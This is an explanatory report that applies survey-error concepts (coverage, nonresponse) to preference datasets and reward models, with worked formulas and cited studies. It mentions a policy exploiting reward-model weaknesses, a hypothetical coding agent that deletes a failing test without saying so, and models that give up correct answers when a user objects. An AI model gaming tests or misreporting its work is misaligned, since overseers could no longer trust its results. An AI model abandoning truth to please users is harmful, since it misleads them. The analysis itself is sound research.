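# Coverage error in preference datasets and the unlearned regions of a reward model

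## Preference data seen as a survey

Coverage error is a mismatch between the population a researcher wants to study and the units that could have entered the sample. The term comes from survey research, where the units are usually people. A telephone poll, for example, cannot reach a household without a telephone, however many calls the pollster makes.

The same kind of mismatch can arise when developers train AI systems. Developers of language models often collect a preference dataset, which consists of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a label for the one that somebody preferred. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the language model further. People have compared only a tiny part of what the language model could write or do, but the reward model also scores the rest. How far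 anyone should trust those other scores depends partly on the dataset's coverage, meaning which responses had a chance to enter a comparison.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the procedure as a problem in statistics. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. This model, or a group of models, produces several responses to a prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries and responses from 21 language models. One prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. For this prompt, the dataset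 records only that preference, not how the participant would have judged a refusal, the right name without the advice, or an invented biography.

To turn such facts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

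P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other response, and 2.13 if the preferred response is 2 points below. Developers often build the reward model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number.

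This loss does not fix the absolute level of the scores. Adding 10 to every response's score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and therefore the predicted probabilities too. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that when a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, comparisons can inform only the weights that affect the difference between two compared responses. If the two responses in every pair had the same length, the labels would carry no information about how to score length.

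Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model against it. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Without some restraint the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. They maximize

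average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is typically the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the policy and reference match, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that were improbable under the reference. The number τ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

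This objective has an exact solution, which shows what the KL penalty does and what it leaves alone:

optimal policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their scores differ by 2, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other at τ = 1, and about 55 times as often at τ = 0.5. The formula doesn't account for the evidence behind a score, so a score based on a thousand similar comparisons has the same effect on the policy as an equal score based on none. Direct preference optimization rearranges this formula so that developers can train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of dataset, so missing comparisons are still a problem.

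### Total survey error

Total survey error is survey researchers' framework for everything that can go wrong between a population and a published estimate. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, trace it to the gaps between real surveys and the ideal conditions under which a random sample gives unbiased estimates. *The total survey error framework*, part of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, mainly separates problems of whom you talk to (representation) from problems of what you learn from the conversation (measurement). *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for survey respondents, lists coverage, sampling and nonresponse as the components of representation. Its components of measurement are validity (whether a question captures the concept behind it), measurement error in the answers, and errors in processing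 them.

The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, as described in Bit by Bit's *Representation*, had both coverage error and nonresponse error. The magazine wanted to predict the US presidential election, so its target population was the voters. Its frame, the set of units from which a sample can come, was a list of 10 million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. It mailed a ballot to everyone on the list, so there was no sampling error. About 2.4 million people replied, and the magazine predicted a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The coverage error arose because owners of cars and telephones in the Depression were richer than other voters and more inclined to Landon. Landon's supporters were also more likely than other recipients to return their ballots, which caused the nonresponse error.

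Survey researchers define coverage error differently. The University of Michigan's *Coverage error* glossary entry counts any departure from a one-to-one match between the frame and the target population, including duplicates and ineligible units. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Statistical Policy Working Paper 17* (1990), a US government report, also counts nonresponse as coverage error. A narrower definition is more helpful for preference data. Undercoverage then means that a unit of the target population is missing from the frame, and nonresponse means that a unit in the frame was selected or shown but did not receive a usable label. To fix undercoverage, a developer has to find or create new responses, while fixing nonresponse may require changing the labeling task.

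An incomplete frame does no harm to an average if the missing units resemble the rest. Suppose the frame leaves out a share w of the target population. The true mean is then (1 − w) × covered mean + w × uncovered mean. Subtract that from the covered mean, which is what a perfect survey of the frame would report, and the result is the coverage bias:

coverage bias = w × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

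Suppose the sampling frame leaves out 20% of the population, and the mean is 0.7 for the covered part and 0.4 for the uncovered part. The survey estimate is then 0.70, but the population mean is 0.64, a bias of 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06. This bias doesn't depend on sample size, so ten times as many interviews from the same frame would make the estimate more precise but leave the bias unchanged.

Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, applied the formula to a telephone survey of 402,578 US adults to estimate the bias if only internet users had taken part. In the survey, 15.0% had not used the internet in the previous 30 days. Among internet users, 14.8% rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 38.2% of non-users. The difference is −23.4 percentage points, and 15.0% of that gives a bias of −3.5 points. The same exclusion produced a bias of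 only −0.7 points for smoking and +1.4 points for binge drinking. Although leaving out non-users would lower the smoking estimate overall, it would raise the estimate by 3.7 points among adults without a high school diploma.

Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, describe coverage bias as a joint property of a frame, a target population and a particular statistic. This applies fairly directly to preference data. The claim that a dataset has good coverage is incomplete until someone states what it should cover and what the scores are for.

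### The people who judge and the behavior they judge

A preference dataset samples from two populations, people and behavior. The people are the annotators whose judgments become labels, and the behavior is the responses they see. Behavior space is the full set of prompt and response combinations that the policy could produce. It includes sequences of actions as well as text, since a policy may search the web or run code before it answers. The survey terms apply to both populations, though they refer to different things in each.

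| Survey term | People who judge | Behavior they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Users of the model, or everyone it affects | Responses on which the scores need to be right |
| Frame | Members of the labeling platforms | Responses that could have entered a comparison |
| Undercoverage | People who never join such a platform | Kinds of response that the chosen prompts and models never yield |
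| Sampling | Which members the developer hires | Which responses the developer draws and pairs |
| Nonresponse | Members who decline the task | Pairs that annotators skip or leave without a usable label |
| Measurement error | Fatigue, misreading, a habit of picking the first option | Pairs so ambiguous that careful annotators get them wrong |

Survey researchers have mostly studied who does the labeling. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that collecting labels resembles running a web survey, since both need accurate answers from the right people. They worry about selection bias among labelers. If the traits that lead people to take up labeling work also affect the labels they give, the labels will be biased. They note that the workers who labeled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, were 22% Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi, and they suggest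 survey weights as a possible correction. They concede in a footnote that they have not defined "population", which could mean the people who use the models or the people the models affect.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use total survey error as part of their argument against fitting AI systems to observed human preferences before deployment. The biases they list are frames that differ from the population of interest, people who refuse to take part, people who take part but refuse certain questions, and answers that lean toward agreement or toward the first option on a list. They note that these biases, unlike ordinary sampling error, do not shrink as the dataset grows. They also argue that a researcher who makes no assumption about the population is in effect making the strongest one, that the sample is sufficient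 for the goal. They are discussing a population of people, but the argument applies equally to a developer who trains a reward model on whatever responses were at hand and makes no claim about which other responses it can score.

The step from people to behavior has some support in the literature. In a survey about television habits, the true value, such as three hours a day, belongs to the respondent. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, observe that in machine learning the true value belongs to the item being judged, and the annotator works more like a measuring instrument. They split the error in a label into parts due to the item, the annotator and the moment. They also discuss tasks where each annotator has their own true value, which probably include many preference judgments. If the quantity of interest belongs to the item, the items form a population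 that can have its own coverage error.

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course that Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught to survey researchers, comes closest to saying this. Its main table covers only people, with "Missing Annotators" under coverage and the choice of annotators under sampling. Beside the table, under the question of what gets labeled, they list "Missing Instances" and "Which instances to label?". The slides then cover several ways to choose instances, including random sampling, sampling where the model is uncertain, sampling for diversity, and active learning, in which the model's current gaps guide the next batch. As normally practiced, these methods address only sampling. They all select from a pool that somebody has already assembled, so an instance that never reached the pool stays missing. The idea of missing instances is Eckman, Gordon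 and Kreuter's, but extending it to everything a policy might do goes further than they do, as do the entries in the right-hand column of this report's table.

Other recent work adapts the survey framework to language models but addresses measurement rather than coverage. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variance in model-graded safety scores. On 141 test items, differences among three AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so adding judges would stabilize the scores more than adding items would. This finding is useful for similar items but doesn't apply to hazards that none of the 141 describes. The paper does distinguish reliability from coverage of the construct, but it leaves coverage to outside data. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*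 (2026) defines bias as the difference between an AI labeler's preference probabilities and a human's for the same pair of responses. A developer could remove this bias from every pair without correcting a poor selection of pairs.

### Where the analogy strains

Nobody can list every behavior a language model could produce. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has around 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, before anyone varies the prompt. Survey researchers face a milder form of this problem when directories leave out too many telephone numbers, so they dial random digits, which gives them a frame without a list. Drawing responses from a language model is similar, with the advantage that the model assigns each response an exact probability, while survey researchers often have to estimate theirs. Prompts don't come with known probabilities. *A Statistical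 Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* assumes a sampling distribution for prompts, but a developer who has pooled user logs, contractor-written prompts and old test questions would struggle to specify the distribution they came from.

A frame of this kind also makes coverage harder to distinguish from sampling. A response with a probability of one in a billion is technically in the frame, but a dataset built from a million draws would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including it. For practical purposes it is missing, like a voter without a telephone in a telephone survey. It seems reasonable to count such responses as outside the frame, though the cutoff then depends on how many responses the developer draws.

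Surveys and reward models also serve different purposes. Total survey error developed around estimates of finite population parameters, such as the share of adults without health insurance. A small coverage gap usually has little effect on such an estimate. Pew Research Center (2015) compared its full survey sample with the part that answered online. Leaving out the offline respondents changed only 9 of 406 estimates by 5 percentage points or more, and more than two thirds by a point or less, largely because the offline group was a small share of the population. Gaia and colleagues cite a less reassuring US study from 2023, in which more than 100 of 542 variables would show biases of at least 5%, some as high as 9%, although under a tenth of the population was offline. Those figures are presumably relative to the size of the estimate, since so small a group could hardly move a percentage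 by 9 points. If so, the two findings are compatible, because a small missing group can have a large relative effect on estimates for rare answers even when it has little effect on those for common ones.

Users of a reward model care more about its scores for particular responses than about its average score. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that the purpose of labeled data is to predict labels for unseen cases. According to the 2026 course, this changes what "representative" means. A survey researcher wants rare groups in proportion to their numbers, while a machine learning researcher oversamples them so that the model can learn where the boundaries lie. A preference dataset that mirrored real use exactly would meet the survey researcher's standard but could contain only three examples of the behavior that matters most. Survey researchers also look beyond means. In *Coverage bias in variances,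 associations, and total error*, Peytchev, Carley-Baxter and Black (2010) studied telephone surveys that left out people with only a cell phone, and they stress that undercoverage can affect other statistics too. Associations are close to what a reward model learns, since it has to learn which features of a response go with approval. Training then searches for the responses with the highest scores, so the errors need not average out, and a small gap in coverage can dominate the result.

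The hardest choice is the target population. It could be the responses that the current model produces, which are easy to sample and likely to match the sampling frame. It could be the responses that people will see after release, when they bring prompts and tasks that the developer did not foresee. Or it could be the responses that the policy will produce during and after training against the reward model.

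The last of these populations has the strongest claim to be the target, because it contains the responses whose scores steer the policy. Developers cannot sample it in advance, because they need the dataset to train the reward model and the reward model to optimize the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that classical ranking models compare a fixed set of items, while here the responses are generated during training, and that an optimized policy may favor outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. Rodemann and colleagues discuss a related loop called reflexivity, in which people react to what others conclude from observing them, so predictions can change the later population. They worry that human preferences will shift, but the population of responses shifts more reliably because training is meant to shift it.

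The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology lists an old way to avoid coverage error, which is to define the target population to equal the frame. A survey of households with telephones has no coverage error if its authors make claims only about households with telephones. A developer could likewise declare the reward model valid only for responses like those in the dataset. This works as long as the policy keeps producing such responses, which the KL penalty encourages but does not guarantee.

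The size of the coverage error depends on which policy's responses the estimate is meant to describe. Suppose the covered responses have a mean true quality of 0.7, the uncovered ones have a mean of 0.4, and 20% of the current model's responses are uncovered. An estimate of average quality from the covered responses is then 0.06 too high. If training raises the uncovered share to 60% and the quality of each kind stays the same, that estimate is 0.18 too high for the optimized policy, even though the dataset and its labels have not changed.

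## How responses are left out of the comparison pool

An annotator can compare a response only if someone supplies a prompt that might lead to it, a model produces it, and no filter removes it first. Developers often make these choices based on cost, licensing or quality, and few publish the details. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the collection of human preferences as among the most opaque parts of training. Nvidia's HelpSteer series is a partial exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one dataset in the series in enough detail to trace it from the prompts onward. The dataset has 40,476 samples, each with a conversation and two candidate responses.

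### Prompts

Wang and colleagues took their coding and multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. Their other prompts came from WildChat, a larger collection that ends in April 2024. People tend not to ask a chatbot for things it plainly can't do, so old logs mostly contain requests suited to old models. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened with their multilingual prompts, since models were weaker outside English in early 2023 and users may have kept their requests simple.

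Old logs also determine which languages appear. The multilingual fifth of the dataset covers 13 languages. Chinese makes up 30% of it and Indonesian 2%, or about 170 samples, while Hindi and Arabic are missing. A public platform covers more languages, but most of them get few votes. According to *mR3* (2025), a paper on multilingual reward models, the 140,000 human votes released by Chatbot Arena span 126 languages, with English accounting for 52%, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%. The other 122 languages average about 300 votes each. *Relic* (2025), which studies reward models for Indian languages such as Bodo and Santali, found so little preference data that it created versions of three English datasets in those languages instead. The resulting data includes the languages but presumably not the questions their speakers would have asked.

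Developers exclude some topics on purpose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a preference dataset built partly from prompts that a language model wrote. The researchers instructed the model to avoid politics, physical and mental health, human rights and several other subjects. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the guidelines encouraged them to raise religion or politics, so those subjects could still enter the dataset.

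Long tasks are harder to include. Wang and colleagues capped the preceding conversation at 2,000 words and collected a label only for the final response. A policy that searches the web, edits files and runs code can exceed that limit, and its worst mistake may come in the middle of the task. *ToolRM* (2025) calls the lack of reliable reward models for tool use a core limitation and contributes 30,000 comparisons from seven tool-calling datasets. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on whole sequences of actions, found that AI judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly. The benchmark doesn't attribute this preference to missing training data, but a dataset of chat responses contains no comparisons that could correct it.

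### Models that write the candidates

For each prompt, Wang and colleagues drew the two responses from different models in a pool of 17, all with licenses that allow commercial use. Lambert describes a different practice, in which developers collect on-policy data by comparing responses from the model they are training or a close relative. This helps training by matching the frame to the policy's current behavior, but it leaves out responses the policy will start producing only later. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that PRISM changed method partway through a conversation, drawing on 21 models for the first turn but taking every later candidate from whichever model had won that turn.

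The narrowest arrangement uses one fixed pair of models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of language models, describes pairing a strong model's response with a deliberately worse one, on the theory that models learn from the difference in quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the dataset for one version, 125,000 of the 260,000 pairs have Qwen3-32B as the winner and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the loser. Nobody judges these pairs, because model size decides the label. If the smaller model gives the better answer, the dataset still records it as the loser, and any habit of the larger model, good or bad, becomes associated with winning.

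Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a habit gives away. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share a of the winning model's responses and a share b of the losing model's. Someone who could see only that feature would guess the label correctly with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + |a − b| / 2

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the accuracy is 75%, and adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower it. In a larger pool, either model may win, so the differences can cancel unless better models generally share the habit. Curci and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on a dataset with many generators and on versions of it with a single pair of generators. Training on the full dataset raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered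 it by 0.1 points on average. An AI judge had labeled the original dataset, so the number of generators may not explain the whole difference, but adding generators without a judge also recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they tested.

A behavior can be missing from the comparisons and still change during training. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Only 11 examples in the Olmo 3 dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model caving in, yet the rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on that dataset. It reached 35% when they used only the fixed-pair method, and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's response was always preferred. The larger model caved in about 22 times as often as the smaller one, and the policy seems to have learned this from many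 small differences between their ordinary responses.

### How different the models are

Adding models helps less if they write much the same thing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models often gave overlapping answers to open-ended requests, sometimes word for word. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute parts of that evidence. They found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original paper's main similarity threshold because both responses answered the same prompt. They also asked 15 models for 750 metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the rest contained dozens of rarer images.

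Because 80.5% of responses include a river, four independent draws would all include one about 42% of the time. An annotator comparing those four responses would have no way to show a dislike of river metaphors. Rarer images do occur, however, so a developer could collect them by drawing more responses or changing the prompt.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares model responses with people's answers to the same prompts, a comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues found missing from the earlier paper. It covers 23 models and 13 languages and measures similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two responses from the same model averaged 0.857, responses from two different models 0.750, and answers from two different people 0.657. Using several models instead of one therefore closes a little over half of the gap to human variety.

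Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness of models' responses begins in pretraining, their first stage of training on large amounts of text, and that later stages reveal or amplify it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety of meaning survives those later stages in Olmo 3. Two finished versions kept 38% and 34% of the pretrained model's variety. On PRISM's prompts, which often concern values, one version lost 78%. Part of the overall loss comes from wrong answers disappearing. That is good for users but a mixed result for a developer collecting comparisons, because a reward model also needs examples of bad responses losing.

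### Sampling settings and filters

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting changes how evenly the probability is spread. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at that setting, a temperature of 2 reduces the ratio to 10, and 0.5 raises it to 10,000. Every token remains possible at any temperature above zero.

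Some sampling settings make certain responses impossible. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) generated four responses per prompt for *HelpSteer*, the first dataset in the Nvidia series, at temperature 1 with a "top-p" of 0.80. With this top-p setting, the model keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.80, and gives every other token a probability of zero. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.15, the model must choose one of them. A response that needs the third token at that point can't appear, however many times the developer samples.

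The number of candidates matters too. If each response shows some behavior with probability p, independently of the others, a set of k candidates includes at least one response with the behavior and one without it with probability

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If a behavior appears in 1% of responses, the chance that at least one candidate shows it is about 2% with two candidates and 4% with four. But using four means generating twice as many responses and giving the annotator twice as much to read.

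Filtering is the last step that removes responses from the comparison pool. Before annotation, the HelpSteer3 team removed tasks with profanity, harmful or illegal content, stereotypes or personal information in either the prompt or the responses. This protects annotators from such material and makes the dataset easier to release, but a reward model trained only on this dataset would have little or no direct evidence on whether a refusal is better than dangerous instructions.

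### Rare behavior and impossible behavior

Most preference datasets compare two responses at a time, and a pair can teach something directly about a behavior only if one response shows it and the other doesn't. If each response shows it independently with probability p, the first alone shows it with probability p(1 − p), and so does the second alone. The total is

probability of a contrast = 2p(1 − p)

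If a behavior appears in one in 1,000 responses, a dataset of 100,000 pairs would have about 200 pairs in which only one response shows it. If it appears in one in a million, the dataset would have 0.2 such pairs on average, and the chance of having at least one would be about 18%. To expect 200, the developer would need 100 million pairs. A behavior that appears in all but one in a million responses is just as hard to learn about, because pairs that differ in it are equally rare.

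Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A behavior with a rate of one in a million would turn up about 1,000 times in every billion responses. They also found that the probability varies a lot from prompt to prompt, with much of the risk in a few prompts. Suppose a behavior appears 10% of the time on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the others. Its overall rate is one in a million, so 100,000 pairs on random prompts would give only about 0.2 contrasts, or pairs in which exactly one response shows the behavior. But 100 pairs on the prompts that provoke it would give about 18. Finding the right prompts can therefore yield far more contrasts than enlarging the dataset, at least for a behavior that somebody has thought to look for.

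All of this assumes that p is above zero. It is exactly zero if a filter removes every instance of the behavior, if the model had no access to the tool involved, or if the response needs a token that top-p sampling excluded. A larger dataset collected in the same way will never include such a behavior, so the developer has to change the step that excluded it. The developer can't tell from the finished dataset whether a missing behavior was rare or impossible, and so needs a record of how the candidates were made.

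### The Community Alignment study

In the study behind Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary sampling leaves out responses that many people want. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that were nationally representative on traits such as age, gender and education. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or for help talking to one's mother, and picked a favorite from four responses. One was the default answer of the language model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers had selected the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them.

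The analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each choice was scored 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension, and a person's score was the average. People differed widely within each of the five countries, but the countries looked similar to one another.

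Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge where each response fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at or above both. In Hindi, several models moved toward traditional and survival values.

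The 41% figure leaves out every case in which a person preferred the default Llama answer, which ranged from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the default answer usually duplicated one of the value positions and would have skewed the scores. The figure therefore describes how people choose among values once the default is excluded, and doesn't mean that 59% of people dislike what models normally write.

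Results for sets of four responses matter more for coverage, because annotators usually see no more than four. With independent sampling at temperature 1, only 15% of these sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, since more varied wording need not bring more varied values.

Zhang and colleagues address this with negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They used a single instruction to have the model write four responses "that represent diverse values" together, so that each could differ from the ones before it. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional responses and 53% for survival-oriented ones.

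Assuming traditional responses were equally likely on every prompt, most of the gain comes from making them more common, and only a little from the negative correlation itself. Coverage of 15% would then imply that about 4% of responses were traditional. Spreading those responses out so that no set contained two would raise coverage only to 16%. To reach 60%, at least 15% of responses must be traditional.

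### The experiment on PRISM prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidates affect what a model can learn by building three datasets from the same PRISM prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the candidates independently. The second kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the candidates together under the diversity instruction. A GPT-4o judge labeled each dataset four times, once in favor of each of the four values. The researchers then trained models on the labels and had the same judge compare each trained model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference.

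The results for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimization, were as follows.

| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

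Zhang and colleagues summarize the win rates of fine-tuned models as rising from near chance to around 70–90%. With the diverse candidates, win rates ranged from 55% to 96% across all their fine-tuning methods and both model sizes. They were lowest for secular-rational values, perhaps because the models already leaned that way. One model asked for variety did better than 21 models sampled independently, which fits the evidence that different models write similar responses.

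The first and last columns are the best to compare, because they share the same prompts, generating model and judge. PRISM's original responses were also shorter, with a limit of 256 tokens. Some reinforcement learning runs don't isolate the effect of the candidates, because the researchers also changed the KL penalty. They did so because models trained on the PRISM responses with a weaker penalty ended up answering "no" to almost everything. The researchers didn't train a separate reward model in any of the experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward models, from methods that learn from the same kind of comparison.

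Using GPT-4o both to label and to evaluate is less of a flaw than it sounds, because the question was whether a model could learn the judge's preferences from a given set of candidates, and testing that requires keeping the same judge. In a check of 120 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with human labels about 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. But a high win rate shows only that the trained model's responses fit traditional values as GPT-4o judges them, and people who hold those values might disagree.

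The study also covers only two dimensions of value, on prompts chosen with values in mind. For the survey, the researchers favored sets whose responses were clearly distinct, and they picked PRISM because its conversations concern values. One clear failure is enough to show that ordinary sampling can fail, but the study gives less reason to think that the remedy works elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the positive result comparatively weaker.

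Using responses written under a diversity instruction is also in tension with the advice to collect on-policy data, because the policy would not produce them by default. Annotators therefore spend time on text that users may rarely see. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the target population. It makes sense for a developer who wants the policy to serve people with different values, but less sense for one who only wants to rank the policy's usual answers.

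An instruction to write diverse responses can elicit only responses that the model can write and would classify as diverse. Llama can write a religious condolence message, though it rarely does so unprompted. But an instruction about values is much less likely to produce a pair in which one coding agent fixes a bug and the other deletes the failing test without saying so.

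## How comparisons go unanswered or are discarded

A pair of responses can reach the comparison pool and still end up without a label. A platform member may decline the job, an annotator may skip the pair, a user may read a reply without rating it, and a developer may discard a label because other annotators disagreed. These losses are all nonresponse. *Total Survey Error framework*, a set of online course notes, defines the resulting bias as the mean among those who responded minus the mean of the whole sample.

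Survey researchers distinguish unit nonresponse, in which a selected person gives no answers, from item nonresponse, in which a participant leaves some questions blank. These terms fit preference data somewhat loosely. A platform member who declines an invitation to label and a user who never touches the rating buttons are both cases of unit nonresponse. An annotator who labels 90 pairs and skips 10 leaves 10 cases of item nonresponse. Ties and labels that other annotators contradict are answers, but if the developer drops those pairs, the reward model gets no usable label from them, just as if they had been skipped.

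### Why a label is missing

Missing labels affect the data differently depending on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations by what affects the chance that a label is missing.

| Type of missingness | What the chance of a label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the pair, the person or the judgment | A server fault deletes 5% of labels, whatever they contain |
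| Missing at random | Only facts that the developer recorded | Annotators skip more of the long pairs, but among pairs of equal length, skipping is unrelated to which response they would prefer |
| Missing not at random | The judgment itself, even among cases that look identical in the records | Users who dislike a reply close the window without rating it |

Labels missing completely at random reduce precision somewhat but cause no bias. Labels missing at random can distort a raw average because short pairs make up too much of it. The developer knows each pair's length and can correct for this, for example by propensity weighting, which gives more weight to kinds of labels that rarely arrive. A reward model may not need the correction, since it takes the responses as input and can learn about long ones from the smaller number of long pairs that annotators did label. If annotators skip every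 pair above some length, the model has no labels to learn from in that range, and the result is the same as undercoverage.

When labels are missing not at random, the developer can't find the bias by studying the labels that arrived, because whether a label arrives depends on information the dataset lacks. Whether labels are missing at random therefore depends partly on what the dataset records. For example, if tired annotators skip more pairs and also judge more harshly, the developer could treat the skipped pairs as missing at random only if the dataset recorded tiredness or a good proxy for it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that preference datasets don't reliably identify the rater and usually don't record time on task, workload or what the rater had seen before.

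### How large the bias can be

A unit's response propensity is the probability that it receives a usable label once someone has seen it. If ρ is the propensity and Y the outcome of interest, the average among respondents differs from the true average by approximately

nonresponse bias = Cov(ρ, Y) / mean(ρ)

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive when units with high outcomes are more likely to respond. The selection bias among labelers that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter worry about is an example.

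Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 replies. Of these, 600 please the user, who then clicks thumbs-up 4% of the time. The other 400 displease the user, who clicks thumbs-down 1% of the time. The developer receives 24 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, so 86% of the ratings are positive although only 60% of the replies pleased the user. The formula gives the same result. Let Y be 1 for a pleasing reply and 0 otherwise. The mean propensity is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028. The covariance is the mean of ρ × Y minus the product of the two means, or 0.024 − 0.028 × 0.6 = 0.0072. Dividing the covariance by the mean propensity gives a bias of 0.257, or about 26 percentage points.

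A higher response rate doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. If pleased users rated 90% of the time and displeased users 22.5%, the overall response rate would be 63% instead of 2.8%, but 86% of the ratings would still be positive because pleased users would remain four times as likely to respond.

The developer sees only the 24 responses from pleased users and the 4 from displeased users, which are consistent with many possible shares of pleasing replies. The true odds of a pleasing reply equal the observed odds, here 6 to 1, multiplied by the displeased users' response rate and divided by the pleased users' rate. The true share of pleasing replies is therefore 86% if both groups respond at the same rate, and 92% if displeased users are twice as likely to respond.

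Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume that displeased users are more likely to respond, the opposite of the example above. They cite a deployed system in which 34% of the ratings were positive, while a corrected estimate put true quality at 83%. If both figures are right, displeased users were about 9.5 times as likely to respond as pleased ones. The 83% is a model's estimate from an earlier publication of the method that Morandi and Viswanathan are developing, so it isn't independent evidence of the bias.

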